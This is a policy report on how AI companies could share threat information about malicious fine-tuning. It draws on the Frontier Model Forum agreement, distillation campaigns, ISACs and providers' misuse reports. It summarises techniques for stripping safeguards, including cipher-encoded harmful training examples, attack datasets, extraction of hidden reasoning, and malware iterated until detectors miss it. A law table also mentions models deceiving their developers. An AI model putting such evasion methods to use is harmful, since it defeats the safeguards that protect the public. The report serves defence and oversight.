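| Safe model development | Synthetic training data that closes known safety gaps | Train a model to refuse encoded requests |
| Incident response | Countermeasures prepared in advance | Plan how to withdraw a harmful tuned model |
| Model evaluations | Benchmarks and attacks by the company's own testers | Add a known trigger phrase to a safety test |
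| Safeguards | Defences against known attack methods | Block a known pattern in uploaded files |
| Safety research | Work on responsible development and independent testing | Study why a few examples weaken refusals |
| Safety guidance | Internal policies and compliance procedures | Decide which customers need approval |
| Monitoring | Detection of odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse | Look for encoded conversations with tuned models |
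| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing gaps in a company's own systems | Run a known attack dataset through the upload filter |

The Forum allows these uses only for safety and security, so a member presumably couldn't use a rival's warning to try to sell to the customer. None of the nine uses explicitly includes refusing a customer or closing an account. A member that receives a warning could clearly watch the customer more closely and then act on what it found, as Lantern's members must. It is less clear whether it could refuse the customer because of the warning alone.

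### Where a fine-tuning case would fit

A gap in file screening is the easiest case to classify under the agreement. If a member finds that its upload filter misses harmful examples written in a certain code, it has found an exploitable flaw in its safeguards. The agreement permits other members to use that information to test their own filters for the same gap.

An attack dataset probably fits the same category, because "other attempts to bypass model safeguards" describes malicious fine-tuning well. "Data poisoning" fits less well, since it usually refers to outsiders tampering with someone else's data. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* mentions "information and artifacts", so members could apparently share the dataset itself as well as a description of it.

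Members could share a banned customer's name under the agreement only if the customer counted as a threat. Someone who opened an account with a stolen card and removed a model's safeguards would qualify, since neither the access nor the change to the model was authorised. A customer who paid with their own card is harder to classify, because the service sells the ability to change the model. A member would have to argue that breaking the terms of service makes the change unauthorised. That reading seems reasonable, but members would be safer agreeing on it before sharing anyone's name.

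The third category would rarely matter, though it might apply if fine-tuning revealed that a model could help with a weapon and the developer's tests had missed this.

The word "frontier" could exclude some cases that otherwise fit a category. Customers mostly tune models, such as GPT-4o or versions of Llama and Qwen, that are older or smaller than the best ones. A member could still justify sharing a technique discovered on an old model if it might work on a new one. Sharing the account details of a person who tuned a small Llama model would be harder to justify.

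Whether the agreement covers a case also depends on the type of harm. The Forum says the agreement is meant to manage key risks to national security and public safety, "including" weapons and advanced cyber threats. That wording could include other harms, but a model that writes phishing emails is unlikely to be a national security risk, and the Forum's summaries don't mention fraud or abuse imagery. NCMEC and Lantern already handle abuse imagery.

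The agreement may cover a method of attack even when it doesn't cover the customer's crime. If a fraudster discovers how to remove a model's safeguards with an innocent-looking file, someone who wants help with a biological weapon could use the same method, so members would have good reason to share it. The provider that caught the fraudster would probably have to keep his email address and card number to itself or share them through another channel.

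The Frontier Model Forum is better suited to doubtful cases than a formal reporting system is. It considers voluntary sharing the better channel for near misses and early warnings, and a rejected training file is usually one of those. It also told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to its slides from May 2026. A member can therefore ask the others about a suspicious file without reporting it to a regulator.

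### What members have shared so far

In February 2026, the Forum reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests in biology or cybersecurity that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. In May, it said the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but did not describe them.

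Neither report discloses how many items members shared, how quickly warnings arrived or which companies contributed. Readers therefore can't tell whether the channel carries a few documents a year or several warnings a week. GIFCT and Lantern publish totals without exposing individual cases, so confidentiality alone doesn't explain the lack of numbers.

The examples in the February report are all technical material. The Forum says members shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, which could include account details, but it gives no example of a member warning the others about a particular person. The agreement is therefore a more promising channel for sharing descriptions of fine-tuning techniques than for sharing a ban list. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the written evidence that the Forum's executive director gave to a US House subcommittee in June, also supports this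 view. Meserole wants such channels to favour meaningful, actionable information over volume.

### Companies outside the agreement

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that the Forum's members do not include SpaceXAI or any startups or smaller companies. That leaves out specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks AI.

A warning shared within the Forum could reach the big cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But a customer whom all three turn away can go to a specialist firm outside the Forum that never received the warning. The specialist firms may also see attacks that Forum members don't, and the agreement gives them no way to share what they see.

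The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with "other frontier AI companies", which may not include firms that fine-tune other developers' models. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than create new ones, but that would work for fine-tuning only if the Forum admitted these firms or found another way to warn them.

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to the chip maker Nvidia, announced plans for another channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). The exchange might suit companies outside the Forum, but it focuses on threats involving AI agents.

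### The distillation campaigns

To distil a model, a developer sends it large numbers of prompts, saves the answers and trains another model on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But a copy of another company's model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had exchanged more than 16 million prompts and answers with the model.

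| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Evidence that Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, and avoiding censored topics | Technical data attached to requests, traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
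| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Individual prompts often looked harmless. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, published the same day, describes five common methods and notes that each has innocent uses, which makes detection difficult.

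The campaigns also changed quickly. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A warning that takes a week to reach other companies could be out of date when it arrives.

Anthropic said in the same announcement that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities, but did not say whether it was doing so through the Forum. In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to share information for detecting distillation.

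### How cautious the members were

Meserole's testimony in June made the cooperation sound much more limited. According to Just Security, he said members had to take a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. In his written testimony, he asked for clear guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law, adding in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

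The Bloomberg report and Meserole's testimony are compatible if members tell each other how to recognize distillation and then decide separately how to respond. This kind of sharing would still be useful against malicious fine-tuning, because a provider can use a description of an attack to improve its own checks without any joint decision about customers. A ban list that every member had to enforce would be far more delicate.

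Just Security goes further and says that US companies are not collaborating to stop distillation, mainly because they fear antitrust law. Its authors helped develop a bill, introduced in Congress in July, that would protect such cooperation, so they have an interest in presenting the law as the main obstacle. They acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may play a part.

### Developments since September

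On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that had started in early July. Its operators wanted the model's protected reasoning, the internal working that OpenAI keeps out of the final answer. They manipulated their exchanges with the model to get at this reasoning, and did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into its stored conversations. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

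Anthropic had accused Moonshot seven months earlier. If both companies are right, the same developer targeted at least two providers within about a year, and each provider had information that would have helped the other.

OpenAI followed with *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November. The company has been banning thousands of accounts a week, sometimes tens of thousands, often by closing whole networks at once, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report also describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained copies of one model on different data. Copies trained on a stronger model's full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than those trained only on summaries and final answers.

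DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written summary, says that OpenAI also shares indicators of these attacks with the industry. It doesn't name the channel or the recipients, so this is weak evidence that sharing through the Forum has grown since June.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

The Forum's March 2025 announcement did not mention distillation, yet a year later members were reportedly exchanging information about it. This suggests that the Forum could also take up malicious fine-tuning without a new agreement.

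Much of the useful information is also similar. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested that companies fighting distillation share account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A provider could share the same information about a fine-tuning customer, with training examples replacing the prompts. Asking other companies can also help, since their sightings corroborated some of Anthropic's findings.

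However, distillation is much easier to recognise by its scale than malicious fine-tuning is. A distillation campaign needs huge numbers of answers, so it leaves patterns across hundreds or thousands of accounts. Malicious fine-tuning can take only one account and one small file, which gives investigators far less to compare. Providers sharing information about it would have to rely more on the contents of the file.

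The commercial incentives differ even more. A distilled model can compete with the original, so each developer has a direct financial reason to stop distillation. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that one use of distillation by researchers is largely accepted, as long as they aren't trying to build a commercial competitor. Meserole said that distillation had helped foreign developers cut the US lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Companies and the government both want to protect that lead.

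A customer who fine-tunes a model to write scams doesn't threaten any provider's market position. The provider that catches him can solve its own problem by closing the account, and a warning mostly benefits its competitors. It may still warn them, to protect the public or in the hope of receiving warnings in return, but the speed and effort with which companies respond to distillation are a poor guide to what they would do about malicious fine-tuning.

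Distillation also mainly hurts developers of leading closed models, several of which are Forum members. Malicious fine-tuning can happen at any company that trains models for customers, including many outside the Forum. Sharing among the six members could therefore do more against distillation than against malicious fine-tuning.

The two problems can overlap in a single training file. Someone without the hardware to train a model could collect answers from Claude and upload them to another company's fine-tuning service. That company would see ordinary-looking examples of good reasoning and might have no reason to suspect anything. Anthropic would have a record of the answers, but no access to the file. The two companies could find the match by comparing fingerprints of the text, unless the customer had reworded the answers first.

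## Information sharing and analysis centres

The Forum's agreement connects six large companies. Banks, hospitals and water companies have long shared security warnings in bigger groups, through their sectors' information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). The US government has planned an ISAC for AI since July 2025, but the plan doesn't specifically cover malicious fine-tuning.

### Inside the financial sector's centre

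FS-ISAC serves the financial industry. According to its *Operating Rules*, which took effect in 2022, only regulated financial firms and trade associations can become full members. Companies that sell security products join on separate terms and can't use the members' chat.

FS-ISAC sets its fees by industry and size, in nine tiers. A firm in the lowest tier gets one login to the alert system, while firms in the highest tier get unlimited logins. Firms in the bottom two tiers don't get the automated feed of indicators, and those in the next three pay extra for it. An AI centre that copied this price list could leave small fine-tuning firms without the feed, although these firms are probably the least able to investigate abuse themselves.

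The centre vets every organisation before giving it access. Each login belongs to one person and requires two-factor authentication, and members must report departing staff immediately. Vetting fine-tuning providers would be harder, because a bank has a licence that the centre can check, whereas anyone who rents a few graphics cards can claim to run a fine-tuning service. An attacker could set up such a company just to read about the attacks that other providers had caught.

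A warning goes through several steps:

1. A member submits a report through the alert system, by chat or email, or directly to the centre's analysts.
2. Software checks that the sender is a member, extracts the indicators and compares them with earlier reports and commercial databases.
3. An analyst assesses the report and prepares an alert.
4. The centre publishes the alert without the sender's name, unless the sender agrees to be identified.
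5. Members read the alert, and their software can collect the indicators from the feed.

Information a member found online counts as a submission only if the member can connect it to an event at its own firm. A similar rule would stop providers from filling an AI centre with published jailbreaks that nobody had tried on their systems.

Removing the sender's name from an alert works well in an industry with thousands of firms, but it would work less well among a dozen AI providers. If an alert described an attack on a fine-tuned Gemini model, every reader would guess that it came from Google. Analysts could leave out the model's name, but other providers need it to judge whether the attack might work on their own models.

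FS-ISAC also publishes a cyber threat level for each of three world regions. A committee of members sets each level, and the global level is the average. Members in most tiers can join regional calls twice a month, and the centre arranges extra calls in a crisis. A threat level would help little with malicious fine-tuning, where an incident can involve just one customer and a small file. Regular calls would be more useful, because investigators could ask whether anyone else had seen something similar.

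FS-ISAC's rules forbid members to use the centre to organise a boycott, and each firm decides for itself how to act on what it learns. Regulators can't use the members' channels, except for staff who need the information to protect the regulator's own systems. FS-ISAC runs a separate forum, CERES, for central banks and regulators. FS-ISAC also has liaison staff at the US and British cybersecurity agencies, but it passes on a member's information only with that member's explicit permission. AI providers would probably want the same protection, since a company that reports a flaw in its upload filter admits a weakness.

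### The Traffic Light Protocol

Most security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to specify how widely a warning may be shared. TLP is a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. The table follows FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, version 2.0, and adds a possible use for each label in fine-tuning cases.

| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use |
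|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the people in the conversation | An early suspicion about a named customer |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Account details, or examples from an attack dataset |
| AMBER | The same, plus clients who need to know | A detection rule for business customers that screen their own data |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public | A general description of a technique |
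| CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to test uploads for encoded text |

The difference between the two AMBER labels matters when the recipient is a cloud company. "Clients" here means people who receive cybersecurity services from the recipient, and a large cloud company sells such services to many businesses. A provider that wants to keep an attack dataset from all of them has to label it AMBER+STRICT.

However, that label also stops an ISAC from forwarding the information. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lets a centre's management pass AMBER information to members but requires the sender's permission for AMBER+STRICT. The sender should therefore add a line such as "the centre may forward this to vetted fine-tuning providers".

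Groups also apply the labels differently. FS-ISAC uses an older set, in which AMBER allows sharing with a member's own service providers but doesn't mention clients. FS-ISAC treats unlabelled information as AMBER, while CISA advises people in a conversation to assume it is CLEAR. FS-ISAC's default would be safer for an AI centre, because a customer's name would then not become public if someone forgot a label.

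The labels have no legal force of their own. FS-ISAC makes them binding through its membership agreement, and former members must still obey the restrictions on RED and AMBER information.

### Record formats

People can read a labelled email, but software needs every sender to put the same information in the same place. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a common format for threat intelligence records. One way to transmit them is TAXII, in which a centre's server holds collections of records and members' software regularly checks it for new ones. FS-ISAC offers its feed through TAXII and through MISP, an open-source sharing platform.

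*STIX Version 2.1* (2021), a standard from OASIS, defines 19 kinds of object for analysts' conclusions, such as "Threat Actor" and "Attack Pattern", and another 18 for observed facts, such as an email address or a file. Other objects link these together. None of these objects is designed to describe a training dataset, an AI model, an adapter or a fine-tuning job.

The table shows what a record might contain for an invented case in which a customer trained a Llama model to write phishing emails. The last column gives the closest match in STIX.

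| Field | Entry | Place in STIX 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Known to the centre, hidden from members | Identity |
| Sharing label | AMBER+STRICT; centre may forward to vetted providers | Built-in labels predate AMBER+STRICT |
| Confidence | High; an investigator read the conversations | Confidence score |
| Network address | One address, to be deleted after seven days | IPv4 Address and Indicator |
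| Payment card | Left out; members can check their customers by private set intersection | None |
| Training file | Hash of the file | File |
| Contents of the file | 5,000 examples, 150 of them harmful | None |
| Fingerprints | MinHash codes for the 150 harmful examples, with the settings used | None |
| Base model | Llama 3.3 70B | Software, at a stretch |
| Training method | Supervised, with a LoRA adapter | None |
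| Adapter | Hash of the adapter; customer could not download it | File, for the hash only |
| Safety test | Answered 2% of harmful prompts before training and 64% after | None |
| Technique | Harmful requests in a cipher, presented as a translation exercise | Attack Pattern |
| Evidence of intent | Customer asked for 40 emails imitating a bank | Note, as free text |
| Action taken | Model switched off and account closed | Note, as free text |

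STIX therefore has fields for the details an attacker can replace most easily, such as a network address, but not for those that would help another provider test its own service. A sender could put those in a free-text note, but the recipient's software couldn't reliably use them. STIX also allows extensions, which can add new fields or object types. Providers would need to agree on one extension, since software written for one company's fields couldn't process another's.

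Several existing features would still be useful. A recipient can attach a "Sighting" to report seeing the same thing, or an "Opinion" to disagree with the sender. The sender can issue a new version of a record if an investigation clears the customer. Few of GIFCT's hashes have any feedback from other members, so an AI centre would have to encourage providers to use these features.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, could help with only the technique row of the table. It gives methods standard names and descriptions, so two providers can tell when they mean the same one. Its entries on poisoned training data and jailbreaks are close to malicious fine-tuning. ATLAS has no fields for the details of individual cases, such as a customer's account, fingerprints or test results.

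There are probably few cases, so providers could start with a shared form that people fill in and read. The form should use fixed field names so that software could take over the processing later without anyone retyping old cases.

### Plans for an AI centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, which would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. The news site Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned the project to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber office. Under the plan, the AI-ISAC would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, which includes banks and power companies. Those firms mainly need warnings of attacks that might hit them, while fine-tuning providers need to know which customers abuse their services.

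In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said an AI information-sharing centre was in development and a draft memo was going through government, but he gave no launch date. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he didn't want to duplicate what companies might already have, and he hoped industry wouldn't later feel the need for a parallel group. But a private body had already taken the name AI-ISAC in October 2025. The government doesn't appear to have launched its own centre since Andersen's remarks.

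The agency may also lack the staff to run one. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said CISA lacked "the bench strength" to take part in planning for AI threats. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported in November that the agency had been absent from public discussion of the administration's new AI security group. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the group discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Such reports would come from victims and might not name the AI service the attacker used.

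*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal from the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation to expand CISA's role by making AI a critical infrastructure sector under its lead. That status can bring free services and real-time threat intelligence from the government. The proposal is unlikely to produce a working centre soon, because a former homeland security official predicted a turf war over which agency would lead.

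In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the IT-ISAC, the technology industry's centre, argues against creating a new body. It compares AI with phishing and custom malware, which are also attackers' tools and don't have their own centres. Its members already discuss AI threats in dedicated groups, and existing centres have trusted ways to exchange sensitive information with the government. The IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but a new organisation would have to rebuild much of what the IT-ISAC already has.

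The comparison fits fine-tuning less well because it concerns criminals who use AI against the IT-ISAC's members, while a fine-tuning provider has the criminal as a customer. Existing centres can still handle some abuse by customers. FS-ISAC, for example, accepts reports about fraud and stolen cards as well as computer break-ins. The IT-ISAC could probably do something similar for fine-tuning if it set up a closed group for the companies concerned.

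Companies can also report to the government without a new centre. CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, from January 2025, explains how they can voluntarily send the agency information about AI-related security incidents and vulnerabilities. This would suit a provider that had found a serious flaw in its own service, but the playbook doesn't create a standing group in which providers share information about customers.

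### GOLD EAGLE

On 14 July 2026, the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that uses advanced AI to help find and fix software vulnerabilities. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with companies that take part voluntarily. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), it collects vulnerability reports, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. It then sends selected reports to VINCE, an established system at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and software makers coordinate a fix.

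This process doesn't suit reports about abusive customers. A vulnerability report goes to the company that can repair the software, and the repair largely solves the problem, but a warning about a banned customer has to reach competitors of the provider that banned them. GOLD EAGLE might accept a report about a bug in a fine-tuning service's upload filter, but that would help other providers only if they had the same bug.

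The choice of host is more relevant. Carnegie Mellon's software institute runs VINCE as a federally funded research centre, a legal form that requires independence and generally forbids competing with private companies. Such an institution could hold attack datasets or run detectors on them without giving one AI provider an advantage over another. But companies would want to know the terms first. Two weeks after GOLD EAGLE's launch, K&L Gates found no published rules on confidentiality and warned that the legal protections under CISA 2015 might not apply automatically. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

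### Choosing a home for fine-tuning warnings

Providers could wait for a new AI centre, use an existing one or try to extend the Forum's agreement.

| | New AI centre | Existing centre, such as the IT-ISAC | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Could include every fine-tuning provider | Could add a closed group for them | Six large companies, none of them a specialist fine-tuning firm |
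| Speed | No launch date for the government's version | Staff and systems already in place | Agreement in force; speed of warnings unpublished |
| Trust | Has to earn it | Established rules, but little experience with fine-tuning | Small group that already shares AI vulnerabilities |
| Government access | Probably close, since the government would help lead it | Established channels; members could insist on giving permission | Members can share without a formal report to a regulator |

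A closed group inside an existing centre looks like the best option for now. It could admit firms such as Together AI and Fireworks AI without waiting for the government or for the Forum to change its membership. Forum members could also join and share technique descriptions from the Forum if the original sender agreed. The group would need its own vetting rules and at least one analyst who understands fine-tuning, because a malware specialist may not know what a failed safety test proves.

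Its members should also pay for it themselves. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) notes that state and local governments have had to take on more of their own cyber defence after changes in federal support for their ISAC. Fees from Google, Amazon and Microsoft could fund a small fine-tuning group and keep the price low for specialist firms, but the big companies shouldn't decide which warnings the smaller ones receive.

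## What AI providers already report about misuse

The large AI companies publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. Any company can read these reports, including the specialist fine-tuning firms outside the Frontier Model Forum. But most of the reports concern scams, hacking and propaganda, and no provider appears to have publicly reported catching a customer doing malicious fine-tuning.

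### How OpenAI and Anthropic report

Between February 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI published a collection of cases about every four months. It has since moved to shorter reports on one or two operations each, and publishing more often gives other providers fresher information. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, covers two Chinese campaigns. In August, OpenAI reported a Russian campaign to promote a supposed research institute and, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, a Cambodian scam operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, covers one Russian and one Iranian case.

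OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) divides most cases into four parts: who the actor was, how they behaved, what they got from the model, and what effect it had. In one case, "Date Bait", a group probably based in Cambodia ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. Social media ads led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where scammers pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". The group also had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, meaning the sum to extract at the end.

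Another provider could look for that workflow among its own customers. The figures are less reliable. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at once, but OpenAI could not verify this.

Anthropic publishes less often and at greater length. After reports in March, August and November 2025, it released *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* in September 2026. The report covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic numbers each actor and describes the targets, the tools and how much of the work Claude did. It chose the most notable and novel cases, so the report is a poor guide to ordinary misuse.

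A separate Anthropic study gives a better idea of what is common. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Anthropic matched the accounts' behaviour to known attack techniques and found that 67.3% had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Other providers could use a similar count for fine-tuning to decide which techniques to test for first, and the count would not identify any customer.

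### Google and Microsoft

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) describes how scammers and state-aligned groups tried to misuse Gemini, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The November 2025 edition of Google's follow-up series, *AI Threat Tracker*, described malware that queries a language model while it runs. One program prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's code so that security software would miss it. Another, which Google attributed to Russian military hackers, got its commands from an open-weight Qwen model hosted by Hugging Face. Google could report on a model it doesn't run because it also has a security business that studies malware, and most fine-tuning firms have no comparable business.

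Microsoft covers AI misuse in its annual *Digital Defense Report* and in separate investigations. In early 2025, it accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of using stolen customer credentials to access AI services, bypass their safeguards and resell the access. Like malicious fine-tuners, the buyers wanted a model that would produce forbidden content, but the group's alleged methods did not include fine-tuning.

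### Indicators and warnings to peers

Anthropic's September report lists indicators for several of the hacking cases, including network addresses, web domains and Telegram group numbers. Another provider could check whether any of its customers had connected from those network addresses. However, the lists mainly describe the equipment the hackers used against their victims, so they would be less help in recognising a hacker who opened a new AI account with a different payment card and email address.

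OpenAI's June report names the two campaigns, shows screenshots of their posts and explains how the operators worked. Investigators can learn from it, but it has no machine-readable list, so they would have to write detection rules by hand.

Even a good list can quickly become useless. Anthropic reports that an actor it links to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard had AI agents check whether security products detected his malware. If any did, the agents rebuilt the malware and tested it again until none flagged it, so a listed hash of the old version would no longer match. A customer could rework a rejected training file in the same way, but the provider might notice the repeated uploads.

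Both companies also pass on information privately. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists sharing as the last of six steps, after investigators have banned the accounts and improved Anthropic's own defences. Anthropic shares with governments, "threat intelligence partners" and the public. In its September report, Anthropic says it shared intelligence with industry partners "where appropriate", but in most cases it does not name them.

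The exchanges between OpenAI and Meta are better documented. A lead from Meta prompted OpenAI to investigate "No Bell", an operation that published articles about African politics and probably came from Russia. In 2026, Meta acted against the supposed research institute on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. Johnson reports that OpenAI shared its September distillation case with groups including the Frontier Model Forum. This is stronger evidence that AI developers share cases through the Forum than anything in the Forum's own progress reports.

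OpenAI can see someone drafting propaganda and Meta can see the fake pages that publish it, so each can supply information the other lacks. Two fine-tuning providers would lack this advantage because they would usually see separate attempts at the same thing.

### The missing fine-tuning cases

OpenAI's June report contains no fine-tuning case, and neither does the section on hacking in Anthropic's September report. The case where one might most expect it is OpenAI's "Date Bait", because the group included a customer with API access and used a chatbot that flirted on demand, which people might well fine-tune a model to do. But OpenAI describes the chatbot as following instructions and doesn't mention any training.

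There are three plausible reasons for the gap, and more than one may apply.

AI providers report few cases of malicious fine-tuning, partly because many criminals don't need it and those who do can tune an open-weight model privately. The hackers in Anthropic's report used ordinary versions of Claude, often through software that split the work among several AI agents. Anthropic would have few cases anyway, since customers can fine-tune only one old Claude model, on Amazon's service.

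In tests by Egler and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool and a purpose-built auditing agent both missed many attacks. If commercial screening has similar weaknesses, providers may be hosting some harmful tuned models without knowing it.

When an automatic check rejects a training file, the customer gets an error message and the matter often ends there without an investigation, so the provider has no case to report. A provider that did investigate might still not publish the case, because explaining how it caught the customer would help others evade detection.

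The best response depends on which of these is the main reason. If there are few cases, a permanent exchange would be little used. If detection is poor, providers should start by sharing techniques and test data, since they have few confirmed abusers to name. If providers are withholding cases, they could start exchanging them as soon as their lawyers agreed.

Providers could publish how many fine-tuning jobs their checks rejected, how many a person reviewed, and how many accounts they closed for malicious fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic already publishes its numbers of account bans and appeals, so providers can release such totals without exposing anyone. A low count could mean that there were few attacks or that the provider's checks missed them. To show which, a provider could have testers submit known attack datasets and publish the share its checks caught.

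### Actors who use several companies' models

OpenAI has reported for almost two years that some of the people it bans also use other companies' models. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) mentions actors, apparently from China, who also used or tried to use another American developer's models. By October, its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described this as increasingly common. The table shows what the reporting company could and could not see in six cases.

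| Case | What the publisher saw | What took place elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and anti-American content (OpenAI, February 2025) | Use of its own models | Use, or attempted use, of another US developer's models |
| Returning Russian influence operation (OpenAI, October 2025) | ChatGPT writing prompts for videos | Other models, which were apparently meant to make the videos |
| "No Bell" (OpenAI, February 2026) | Articles and posts about African politics | An image that appeared to come from Gemini |
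| Chinese "cyber special operations" (OpenAI, February 2026) | A refused plan and edited status reports | An operation that apparently went ahead without OpenAI's models |
| Hotel Wi-Fi espionage (Anthropic, September 2026) | Hackers using Claude to build and run their tools | Theft and malware on guests' devices, a method Microsoft had described in July |
| Attacks on AI companies (Anthropic, September 2026) | Intrusions that used Claude | Stolen keys for several providers' models |

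The Chinese case is the clearest example of a refusal that seems not to have stopped an operation. A ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead. The reports also described running AI models locally, especially Chinese ones, and a warning to other American providers would have done little to prevent that.

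In the other cases, the actors mostly used different models for different jobs, such as ChatGPT for text and Gemini for pictures. This shows that they have accounts with several providers, but not that customers take training files rejected by one company to another.

These cases are harder to connect when attackers use stolen API keys, which are a kind of password that applications use to reach a model over the internet. One group in Anthropic's report tricked an AI company's test system into revealing its keys for several providers, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. In another case, a French-speaking hacktivist collected keys that people had left exposed in public software packages and switched between them so that his requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

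Someone who steals an API key that permits fine-tuning could start a job in the owner's name. If the provider then shared the account details, it would be warning its competitors about the victim. The provider should first check whether the owner recognises the job and, if not, share the IP address the thief connected from instead of the account details.

### What governments require

Some AI developers must also report serious incidents to governments. California's SB 53 has required this since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require it from January 2027. The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply.

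| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, or after developers lose control of a model; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police |
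| RAISE Act | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, with the code | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

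A blocked fine-tuning job would almost certainly not qualify under any of these laws, because they mostly cover harm that has already happened and a blocked job harms nobody. The main exception, SB 53's rule on deceptive models, concerns what a model does to its developer and doesn't involve customers.

Misuse of a tuned model might qualify as a reportable incident if the harm were serious enough. If a customer removed a model's safeguards and used its advice to poison someone, the death could make this a serious incident in the EU. In California, it would depend on whether fine-tuning counts as "unauthorized" modification of the model's parameters. A developer could argue that it doesn't, because the customer paid for a service that modifies models and an adapter leaves the original parameters unchanged. Phishing emails from a tuned model would fall far short of California's threshold for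 catastrophic harm, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

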